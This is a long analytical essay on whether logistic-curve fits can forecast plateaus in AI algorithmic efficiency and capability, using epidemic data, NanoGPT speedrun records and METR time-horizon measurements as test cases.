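Simulations suggest that the data must extend at least to the inflection point, and often well beyond it. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the true ceiling was 1 and each dataset had 16 noisy points. The fitting program found no answer with data up to the inflection point. With data up to 88% of the ceiling, it succeeded, but its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to 95%, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18. Adding points didn't help where the program had failed. The post concludes that a few points spread across the curve are better than many at one end.

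The simulations that Modis ran with Debecker are more optimistic, with an error of at most 20% in the ceiling when the data cover half of the curve. Their paper, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), provides tables of the likely error for a given precision of the data and share of the curve covered. It gives 90% confidence for the 20% figure, although Modis later quoted 95%. The result also requires each point to be accurate to better than 10%, and few efficiency measurements are that accurate. A forecaster also has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve.

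Epidemics offer a test on real data because the final number of cases eventually becomes known. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. The fits changed little without the earliest days but became much less stable without the latest ones. R-squared was above 0.99 for every fit, so it could not be used to detect the instability.

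Early COVID-19 forecasts often proved far too low. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, fitted a Richards curve and predicted a final total of 1,760,569 US cases. The official count eventually passed 100 million. Much of the error came from later waves and new variants, which a single S-curve can't represent. New methods could cause the same kind of error in a forecast of AI efficiency.

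Forecasts improved once the turning point had passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. The second phase's turning point was on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave an estimated total of 223 cases, with an interval from 200 to 247. The estimate rose to 271 with data up to 29 May and settled at 249 by 6 June, just outside the first interval.

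In the Toronto outbreak, the researchers could detect the turning point after a delay of seven days. The outbreak's fitted growth rate was about 0.35 a day, while efficiency that initially triples each year has a growth rate of 1.1 a year. Adjusted for this difference, seven days of the outbreak correspond to roughly two years of algorithmic progress. The delay for AI could be longer than that because efficiency series have far fewer data points.

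*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* similarly found that estimates of the final number of Zika cases in Brazil stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. The paper improved these estimates by using the mosquito season to narrow down when the turning point would come, but forecasters of algorithmic efficiency have no comparable information about timing.

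### Ceilings that only the smallest models reached

Researchers can sometimes continue an AI training run until it levels off, but this quickly becomes expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026, studied small language models trained to solve chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. Its main analysis covered 36 runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. It could estimate ceilings only for the ten runs with the smallest models, because no others came close enough to a plateau. The fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and were higher for models that had learned to predict human chess moves better before reinforcement learning began.

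The paper estimates that determining the ceilings of larger models would take roughly ten times as much reinforcement-learning computation per run. This is probably partly because each step requires more computation. A 680-million-parameter model uses 34 times as much computation per unit of text as a 20-million-parameter one, so the same amount of computation allows much less training.

For the main analysis, the researchers instead measured how much the score rose with each tenfold increase in computation. On an S-curve of the ScaleRL type, this slope is:

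slope = γ × ln(10) × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀)

R is the current score, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling and γ the steepness. The slope depends on both A and γ, so different combinations can produce the same slope. If a model starts at 5% and has reached 15%, a ceiling of 30% with a steepness of 1.36 gives the same slope as a ceiling of 60% with a steepness of 1.

The slope was still useful for prediction. The researchers left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the others, using only the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on before reinforcement learning. The typical error was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they left out all the runs with the largest model, the error for those runs was 0.048. They caution that a straight line over this range is not evidence that scores can keep rising without limit.

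### What early data can support

Early data are much better evidence about the growth rate than about the ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, measurements from the early and middle parts of the curve gave a tighter estimate of the growth rate and starting level than the same number spread over the whole curve. A reader of *Trying to fit a logistic curve* repeated its experiment with a Bayesian method and 10,000 points from the early part of the curve. The 90% interval for the growth rate was 0.91 to 1.01, and the true rate was 1, but the ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly identified. If efficiency tripled every year, six yearly measurements with errors of 26% would narrow the estimated growth to between about 2.7 and 3.3 times a year.

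The growth rate can be enough for a short-range forecast when efficiency is far below its ceiling. If efficiency is at 5% of its ceiling, an exponential forecast will be 10% too high after one year, 40% too high after two, and more than twice the true value after three. At 25% of the ceiling, the forecast will be 50% too high after one year. A forecaster with one measurement a year could not tell these cases apart, so even a two-year forecast should allow for a noticeable slowdown.

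Sometimes the data also rule out low ceilings. The ceiling must be at least as high as the best efficiency achieved, allowing for measurement error. If growth is logistic with a baseline of zero, the shortfall formula can give a higher minimum. A forecaster who knew that efficiency was at most 20% below its early exponential would know that the ceiling was at least five times the current level. Existing data are too noisy to establish so small a shortfall. With six yearly measurements and errors of 26%, the absence of a visible bend would rule out only ceilings below about one and a half times the latest value.

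Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating any ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, because such estimates tend to be around twice the current level and the true ceiling is often far higher. If damping increases rapidly as soon as growth begins, they would treat the estimate as an upper bound instead. The Gompertz curve is a counterexample to this second rule. Its growth rate falls from the start, yet applying the three-point formula to exact values at 1.8%, 13.5% and 36.8% of its ceiling gives a logistic ceiling only 45% as high as the true one.

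An estimate of the ceiling can also be much too high. If efficiency grows exponentially until it is close to a hard limit, accurate early data will lie on an exponential, and a logistic fit will put the ceiling far above the real one or give no finite ceiling. A lower bound from a fitted curve is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the slowdown begins gradually.

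## A case with dense data: the NanoGPT speedrun

The six-point AlexNet series is too short to test a plateau forecast, but a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has produced a much longer one. Contestants try to set a record for how quickly they can train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, using eight H100s, a type of Nvidia processor. The starting time was 45 minutes, which is how long Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took in May 2024 to replicate the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

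Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's official page, lists the rules. Contestants can't alter the training or test text, and they must show statistically that their average loss meets the target. They also can't use some slow compiler settings, but they can change anything else, including the network's design and the low-level code.

The contest suits curve fitting unusually well. The target and the hardware stay the same, so a forecaster doesn't need a scaling law or guesses about how much computation a company used. Every record has a date, and nearly all have public logs. The contest measures time rather than computation, and better software can save time without reducing the number of operations. In the first eight months, though, most of the gain came from training on less text. The text used per run fell almost 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words)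 to 0.73 billion, while the time fell 15-fold.

| Date | Record time | Speedup since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 minutes | 3.8× |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9× |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 15.3× |
| 25 May 2025 | 2.98 minutes | 15.1× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 35× |

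The latest record found is from June 2026, which Wang (2026) credits to an automated research system from the company Recursive. The record time appears to rise in early 2025 because a change in the timing rules added about four seconds to the existing record. Nobody set a new record between 26 January and 24 May 2025. Two records in late May cut the time by only about 1% combined, and it stayed near three minutes until July.

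### A forecast from July 2025

Anyone who fitted a logistic curve in July 2025 would have concluded that the contest was almost over, as the reconstructed fits in the next table illustrate. No forecaster is known to have published these fits at the time. Each fit uses the record that stood on the first day of every month from June 2024, because a plain list of records would give almost no weight to months without progress. The curve is a logistic in the logarithm of the speedup, with its baseline fixed at 1.

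| Data up to | Monthly values | Speedup at that date | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2024 | 7 | 9.7× | none |
| 1 January 2025 | 8 | 12.6× | 18× |
| 1 February 2025 | 9 | 15.0× | 16× |
| 1 July 2025 | 14 | 15.1× | 15× |

With the records available in December, the fit keeps improving as the ceiling rises, so the data don't determine a ceiling. A month later the fit gives a finite ceiling, and by July the estimate has settled at a 15-fold speedup. The July fit has an R-squared of 0.98 and, by the standard margin-of-error formula, a 95% interval from about 13 to 18. Fitting the speedup instead of its logarithm also gives a ceiling of about 15. The record speedup passed 18, the top of the interval, by the autumn, and by March 2026 it was twice the fitted ceiling.

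Unlike forecasts that fail because their data end too early, this one had more than enough data by the usual rules of thumb. The fitted inflection point is around 1 November 2024, so the July data extend eight months past it and reach about 99% of the ceiling. The margin of error was too narrow partly because the formula treats each month as an independent measurement, although the last six values are almost the same record counted six times. An interval that corrected for this would still have assumed a single S-curve, but the series turned out to have a second rise.

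Two signs in early 2025 suggested that a 15-fold speedup was not a hard limit. On 20 January, a run that split the text into tokens in a different way finished in 2.77 minutes, 16 times faster than the starting time. It didn't count as a record because the rules fix the tokens. The other sign came from the contest's second track, which uses a larger model of 350 million parameters and a loss target of 2.92. Its record fell from 29.3 minutes in January to 24.5 in April, while the small-track record did not change. A compiler setting that the second track permits may explain some of this drop, but contestants were still finding improvements on the larger model. You Jiacheng, who contributed to five of the last seven small-track records before the pause, set three of the six new records on the second track.

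### Borrowed and invented improvements

In April 2026, METR classified the first 77 records by where each idea came from, with the help of an AI coding assistant. Ideas imported directly from a paper or a software library made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from earlier work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to a total speedup of about 31.

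The first 20 records, up to January 2025, relied almost entirely on borrowed ideas. Karpathy's starting code was a fairly plain replication of GPT-2 and left out many improvements that researchers had published since 2019. In November 2024, for example, one contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to a newly released library for attention, the part of the network that relates words to each other. The only invention among these records was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted. After January 2025, a third of the records came from inventions.

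The first S-curve probably got its shape because contestants progressed quickly while working through a backlog of known techniques, then slowed as the backlog ran low. The fitted ceiling roughly reflected how much improvement those techniques could provide, so it was poor evidence about what contestants could invent. Sandberg and colleagues describe this problem for any process whose later stages have different causes from its earlier ones.

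METR also graded the records by how hard the idea was to find. The two easier grades account for a factor of about 21, which leaves only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. Some of the deep ideas came late, including a new form of attention in record 58 and a new way to feed pairs of neighbouring words into the network in record 62. The grades are one analyst's judgement, and they cover only successful ideas, so they can't show whether the share of attempted ideas that worked fell over time.

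### About 16 hours of work for each 1%

In July 2026, METR estimated that the records set since January 2025 had taken about 16 hours of human work for each 1% reduction in training time. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,400, which METR rounds up to $2,500.

Two kinds of evidence support the estimate. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants about six of their records, which together cut the time by 9.8%. They remembered spending 142 hours on them, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also gave the code and discussion behind every record to a language model, which estimated an average of 10 hours for each 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the model's total was 37% below what the contestants reported. Correcting for that multiplies its estimates by 1.58, which raises the average to about 16 hours for each 1%.

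The cost hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR compares this with a standard model from the economics of research:

growth rate of speed = research effort × speed^(−β)

If β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before. Over this range, speed doubled and the effort per percentage gain stayed the same, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. With steady effort, speed would then grow exponentially, with no sign of a ceiling. METR finds this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. It didn't hold before record 19, when a 1% gain cost only about $200 of the contestants' time, partly because other researchers had already done most of the work.

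The exact figure of 16 hours is very uncertain. The correction factor is based on only six records, and its margin of error runs from 1.07 to 2.62. For one of those records, the language model estimated 7 hours and the contestant reported 40. The estimate also leaves out background thinking and discussion, on which one contestant said he spent about 500 hours over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contestants reported. The steadiness is a little more certain, because both contestants said that improvements had not become quicker to find with experience. Their skills and tools got better, but the remaining ideas became scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

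If returns are steady, the pace depends mostly on how much people work on the problem. At 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, halving the record time takes about 1,100 hours. One person working full-time would need about seven months, and a dozen hobbyists working ten hours a week each would need about nine weeks. METR found that 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup, so the pace can change sharply when a few people join or lose interest. Contestants set two records between February and May 2025, then more than fifty in the next ten months.

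Loss of interest may therefore have contributed to the pause, alongside the shrinking backlog. We can't tell from the records how much each contributed, because nobody logged the failed attempts. The contestants METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A few months without a record could mean that nobody was trying, or that many people were trying and failing. Only the second is evidence of a ceiling, but a forecaster can't tell them apart by plotting speed against date.

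AI systems may change the amount of effort again. METR had six language models try to improve the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each. The two best models improved it by about 1.5% and 1%, while two older ones made no gains that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of the better models' gains, since some of their changes worked only for this exact target. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, published logs of about 10,000 runs from its own experiments with AI agents. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Automated work had reached the front of the contest by June 2026, when the Recursive system cut the record by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. A curve fitted to the years of mostly human effort can't be used to predict what happens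 if such work becomes cheap.

### A power law for record improvements

Forecasters can also model the size of each improvement instead of fitting a curve to the dates. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* did this for video-game speedruns, in which players compete to finish a game as quickly as possible. It used 1,731 world records in 25 categories. If Tₙ is the time of the nth record, the model is:

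log(Tₙ / Tₙ₊₁) = c × n^b

The constant c sets the size of the first improvement, and the negative exponent b determines how fast later improvements shrink. If b is below −1, they shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the times approach a floor above zero. If b is −1 or higher, the sum grows without limit, and the times keep falling towards zero.

Over the first 50 records in each category, the average exponent was −0.934, with a 95% interval from −1.011 to −0.858. Individual categories cluster around −1, so the data don't show whether a typical speedrun has a floor, even though every game takes some minimum time to finish. A fit to only the first ten records gives −1.297, with an interval entirely below −1. A forecaster who stopped there would have found clear evidence of a floor, which the next forty records would have removed. The power law can therefore produce a false plateau,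 much as a logistic can.

On machine-learning benchmarks the exponent was about −0.5, with no sign of a floor. The paper still predicts a floor on most benchmarks, because some errors are probably unavoidable, and suggests that progress will change character as models approach it.

The next table shows how much the model's forecast for NanoGPT depends on the exponent. It lists forecasts for record 77 with three different exponents, with c set so that the model matches the 15-fold speedup at record 20.

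| Exponent b | Speedup forecast for record 77 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| −1.30 (video games, first 10 records) | 25× | 65× |
| −1.00 | 43× | none |
| −0.93 (video games, first 50 records) | 51× | none |
| Actual result | 31× | unknown |

On a logarithmic scale, all three forecasts are closer to the actual result than the logistic's ceiling of 15, because the power law predicts that improvements will shrink but not end. The power law has an advantage, however, because it predicts the size of the next improvement but not when it will come. Someone forecasting in July 2025 would also have had to predict that 54 more records were only months away. The improvements don't follow the power law closely either. With an exponent of −0.93, the improvement at record 76 should be less than a third of the one at record 20, but METR found that the average gain per record has stayed about the same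 since January 2025.

To forecast over time, the paper adds a second model, for the gaps between records. In the video-game data, the two models together had a typical error of 3.17% eight weeks ahead, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change. The improvement is real but small, and it covers a short period. The paper also notes that some categories switch suddenly from slow progress to fast, which its model doesn't represent. The NanoGPT series made the same kind of switch in July 2025.

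### How far the results generalise

The speedrun is one small model, and its pace is a poor guide to AI as a whole. Its 31-fold gain in 22 months works out to more than sixfold a year, but much of that came from catching up with earlier research. Between January 2025 and March 2026, when catching up mattered less, the gain was about 1.9-fold a year. METR cites two analyses that go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019, one by Parker Whitfill and one by Hans Gundlach, who led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Both find that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. For the total gain, Whitfill estimates that training on the same hardware is 707 times faster, including gains from software that makes better use of the processors, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost.

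Some measures give a faster rate because they include more than algorithmic progress. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for a larger version of GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, partly because of cheaper processors.

Some of the contest's methods do work on larger models. Karpathy took many of his savings from the speedrun. In October 2024, contestants applied their methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the contest's model, and matched GPT-2's performance on a standard test for $233 instead of $576. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the same methods had made training the small model more than three times faster. The organisers agree that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. A contest with a small fixed model also can't measure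 scale-dependent gains, whose size changes with the amount of computation.

A run now lasts little more than a minute, so fixed overhead such as loading data takes up a growing share of the time. This overhead could make the record plateau even if training methods were still improving. Counting operations and text as well as seconds would help to distinguish such a plateau from a slowdown in the methods themselves. A plateau may still be far off. METR takes the roughly 700-fold gain since 2019 as a reason to expect many more improvements, although past gains are only weak evidence of how many remain.

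## A plateau forecast compared with later models

The logistic fits to the speedrun records were reconstructed after the event. A published S-curve for METR's time horizons can be checked more directly, because METR has since measured models that the fit did not include. Time horizons measure capability rather than algorithmic efficiency, so this case can't show whether efficiency is levelling off. But the statistical problem is much the same, with few data points, large measurement errors and an unknown ceiling.

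### METR's exponential trend

METR calculates the trend in two steps. It first gives each AI model a set of software and research tasks, 170 in the original suite, that take skilled people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β is the steepness, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. This S-curve describes one AI model across tasks of different lengths and doesn't imply a plateau over time.

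The second step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

Apart from the resemblance between an early logistic and an exponential, METR's reason for not fitting a logistic was that it had only 12 frontier models. A two-parameter line already fit them with an R-squared of at least 0.96, so METR expected extra parameters to overfit. It rejected a curve with accelerating exponential growth for the same reason. It did note that o3 was well above the long-run line, and that models from 2024 alone suggested a doubling time of 143 days.

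### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani published the competing fit in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a three-parameter logistic curve, with its baseline fixed at zero, to 15 record-setting models from METR's data, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, five months before the last model in the data, and they concluded that a plateau in the near future was at least plausible.

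They presented this as contradicting METR, which by their account had found an inflection point far in the future. But METR's appendix on alternative curves gives no inflection date and only explains why METR thought nobody could estimate one.

The sigmoid's lower mean squared error (27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential) is little evidence in its favour, because the two fits minimised different kinds of error and neither was tested on new models. If the horizons are in minutes, the sigmoid's typical error is about 5 minutes, which is 5% of o3's horizon but 150 times GPT-2's.

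Both the preprint and *Position*, the conference version, disclaim any rigorous forecast, although the conference version has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. *Position* also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts. The disclaimer is fair, but an inflection date implies a forecast. This curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so accepting the June 2025 midpoint means accepting a limit on every later model.

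### Newer models and the ceiling

o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Doubling that gives a rough limit of 3 hours 40 minutes for the sigmoid. If the horizon grew at METR's long-run rate during those seven weeks, the limit would be about 4 hours 20 minutes.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, within a week of the last model in the fit. METR estimated its time horizon on the original task suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the ceiling. The estimate predates the preprint, since METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) discussed its error bars in January.

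Those error bars are too wide for the Opus 4.5 result to settle the matter alone. The lower end of its 95% interval is 1 hour 49 minutes, and the note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual values, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon, including the horizons that determine the ceiling. But the measurements depend on very few tasks that take between one and four hours, which is where the sigmoid bends. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, counts only 14.

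The 2026 measurements are much further from the ceiling, although METR changed its methods. In January it moved to a suite of 228 tasks, which raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes. It then corrected its regression, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. A penalty on steepness had made the fitted success curves slightly too shallow, which tended to lengthen the estimated horizons of strong models. After the correction, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

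The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 is therefore about three times the sigmoid's ceiling, and the one for Mythos Preview is about four times. The new suite can't plausibly explain the gap, because it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. Even if it had lengthened every horizon by half, the ceiling would be at most 6½ hours, about half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

METR's exponential forecast was also inaccurate. The next table compares the sigmoid with three exponential forecasts. METR's central extrapolation reaches a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029, and the second row gives the horizons on that line at the release dates of the two Claude models. The forecasts in the next two rows start from o3 instead.

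| Forecast | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ceiling | 3.7–4.3 hours | 3.7–4.3 hours |
| METR's long-run line | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Doubling every 207 days from o3 | 3.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days from o3 | 5.4 hours | 7.7 hours |
| METR's estimate | 4.8 hours | about 12 hours |

All four forecasts for Opus 4.6 are too low. METR's long-run line is off by a factor of more than four, a larger error than the sigmoid's, though the sigmoid was fitted with seven more months of data than METR's line, which used none after April 2025. The newer models are strong evidence against a plateau at around four hours, but they don't show that growth follows a steady exponential. Forecasters who didn't rely on a fitted curve could also be too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR employee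 writes that the software forecasts she made in mid-January already felt "much too conservative".

### A product of two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which separates the basic ability of a language model from the gains due to reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The base component b and the reasoning component r are both sigmoids in the release date d, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. The two components multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. The researchers fitted this model to the record of which tasks each AI solved, rather than to the finished horizons. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. According to this fit, reasoning became the main source of growth as the gains from larger models and more data were fading.

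A theorem in the paper describes what such products do in general. It takes k sigmoids of equal steepness, with inflection points spaced α apart, and multiplies them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

If α is at least 2, the product has three phases. Before time 0, which is one interval before the first inflection point, it grows in proportion to exp(kx). From then until the last inflection point, it is approximately exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After that, it stays above a quarter of its ceiling.

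These phases follow from the growth law for a single logistic. Each sigmoid's proportional growth rate starts near 1 and falls to 0, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' rates. With three well-separated sigmoids, the product's rate starts near 3, falls to about 2 once the first has levelled off, then to 1, and finally to 0. The product keeps rising, but its proportional growth slows from the beginning.

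The theorem assumes the number of sigmoids, so it doesn't show that AI has a last component. The paper leaves open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come. The theorem's product of sigmoids also can't speed up on a logarithmic scale, but time horizons appear to have done so after 2024. The fitted model can speed up because its reasoning term contributes nothing before o1-preview in September 2024.

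The errors the paper reports for its different models are weak evidence of which shape is right. The product of sigmoids has a mean squared error of 203.69, more than seven times that of the single sigmoid. A version with exponentials in place of the sigmoids has an error of 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve. Yet METR's curve is a special case of this version, with the reasoning term reduced to almost nothing. If both fits had minimised the same error, the more flexible one could not have had a larger error, so most of the difference must come from the fits minimising different quantities.

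The product model plateaus later, with projections similar to those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extrapolating to that date with METR's doubling time gives a horizon of about 4 hours from the long-run line and about 8 hours from o3. Opus 4.6 had passed both values by February, so the product model's projections were probably too low well before the plateau was due.

The forecast's ceiling is harder to test. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the reasoning component could contribute at most another factor of two after June 2026. The base component was long past its inflection point and probably had little left to add. That would put the ceiling very roughly between 8 and 16 hours. Mythos Preview is at or above the top of this range, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

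The main claim, that growth fades after mid-2026, therefore remains open. If METR's estimates for the next few models were all "at least 16 hours", capability might have levelled off, or the suite might have too few hard tasks to measure further growth. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a statistician who works with METR says that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have completion times from people who finished them. The times for the others are estimates.

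### Comparisons with other curves

In a post, Jonas Moss examined whether METR's data can distinguish a plateau from continued growth. He fitted four shapes to results for models up to GPT-5.2: a straight line, two accelerating curves and an S-curve with a ceiling. The shapes describe ability, which in his model corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. All four fitted about equally well.

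Their forecasts differed widely. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the faster of the two accelerating curves reached it in November 2027. The S-curve almost never reached it. A METR researcher replied that the straight line or a slightly accelerating curve would probably fit best if the data went back to 2019. Moss repeated the analysis with the older models and again found that the curves fit almost equally well.

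Moss compared the shapes with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model predicts each result from all the others. This is better than an in-sample error but still a weak test of a forecast, because the other results include later ones. For example, the model can predict how an AI released in 2024 performs on a task using that AI's results on other tasks and the results of its successors.

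Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses expanding-window cross-validation, a test that is closer to real forecasting. It fits each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicts the later data, then adds one observation and repeats. For time horizons, the first cutoff is January 2024. Before running the comparison, Epoch AI chose the typical error over the following six months as its main criterion. It also calculated errors for the next data point and over 3, 9 and 12 months.

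The study fitted eight curves to four measures of capability: METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best forecasts on the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

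On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

These results are evidence against a slowdown in the period they cover, but Epoch AI did not test a plateau forecast. None of its eight curves has a ceiling, and only the two that allow separate straight segments could have shown slower growth. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because nobody would have thought to divide the series into reasoning and non-reasoning models before the first reasoning models existed. Like the product model of Ge and colleagues, it treats reasoning as a separate source of progress. The two models differ on whether that source is about to run out, and the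 past data provide very little evidence either way.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian criticized the measurements themselves in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, fitted to results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

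To check their estimates, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks, fitted the model to four-fifths of the families and predicted the results on the rest. Their method did better than a version of METR's on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models the two methods gave nearly the same results, so the critique doesn't make the four-hour ceiling more plausible. Nguyen and Fithian also say they don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons.

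Their finding makes a future plateau harder to interpret. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty will rise with length beyond that. If it rises steeply, a large gain in ability will lengthen the horizon only slightly, and the trend will flatten even though AI is improving as fast as before. If difficulty hardly rises, horizons will jump. Nguyen and Fithian suggest also plotting estimated ability. In the current data, rescaled ability follows METR's horizons almost exactly, so a later divergence would suggest that the task scale had caused the change in trend.

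### How to run a fair out-of-sample test

A forecaster should fix the forecast before seeing the data that will test it, and publish the formula, the fitted parameters, the last model included and an interval for the ceiling. If only an inflection date is published, readers have to work out what result would count against the curve. Here, that result had to be estimated from o3's horizon.

Every curve should then be fitted to the same models, up to the same cutoff. The comparison in the table above doesn't do this, because the data for METR's line end in April 2025 and the data for the sigmoid end in November. The test should also use the same measure of error for every curve, preferably in logarithms. It should include an exponential, a logistic curve for the horizon, another for the horizon's logarithm, and a forecast of no change. Epoch AI's procedure would work well with these additions.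 Repeating the test from many cutoff dates makes it less likely that a curve performs best by luck, although the results overlap and so are not independent.

The test also needs enough time for the forecasts to diverge. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so one measurement can't clearly distinguish two forecasts until they differ by about a factor of four. If the sigmoid levels off at four hours, an exponential must therefore reach 16 hours. Starting from o3 and doubling every 207 days, it would get there in January 2027. METR's measurements also stop being reliable at 16 hours, so at this long-run rate METR would have run out of usable tasks just as the test became informative. The forecasts could be distinguished earlier only because progress was much faster.

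When the task suite changes, the forecaster should measure the old models on the new suite and refit every curve to the data up to the original cutoff. The same applies to algorithmic efficiency when the target changes or there is a new estimate of how much computation improves performance. A result such as "at least 16 hours" should count only as a lower bound. It can rule out a ceiling of four hours, but it can't confirm or exclude one of 30 hours.

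A single failed forecast is also weak evidence about plateau forecasts in general. Astral Codex Ten lists several that predicted a plateau too early and puts a paper on METR's graph first. The list also includes years of forecasts that growth in solar power would level off, while installations kept rising at the same rate. The list is a good warning, but it consists of forecasts chosen because they failed. Estimating how often such forecasts are right would require collecting them when they are published and following up on all of them, including any that correctly predicted a plateau.

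## Why progress levels off or fails to

Progress in algorithmic efficiency can slow for different reasons. A technique may stop yielding gains before another replaces it, the growth in computation that makes a technique useful may end, or research effort may grow more slowly than before. Any of these can flatten the efficiency curve, but they affect other data differently.

### One technique after another

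Suppose researchers find four techniques, each of which eventually cuts the computation needed for a fixed result tenfold. Each technique's gain, measured as the logarithm of efficiency, follows a logistic curve and takes about 4.4 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its full size. A new technique reaches its midpoint every three years. The table gives each technique's contribution in orders of magnitude.

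| Year | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
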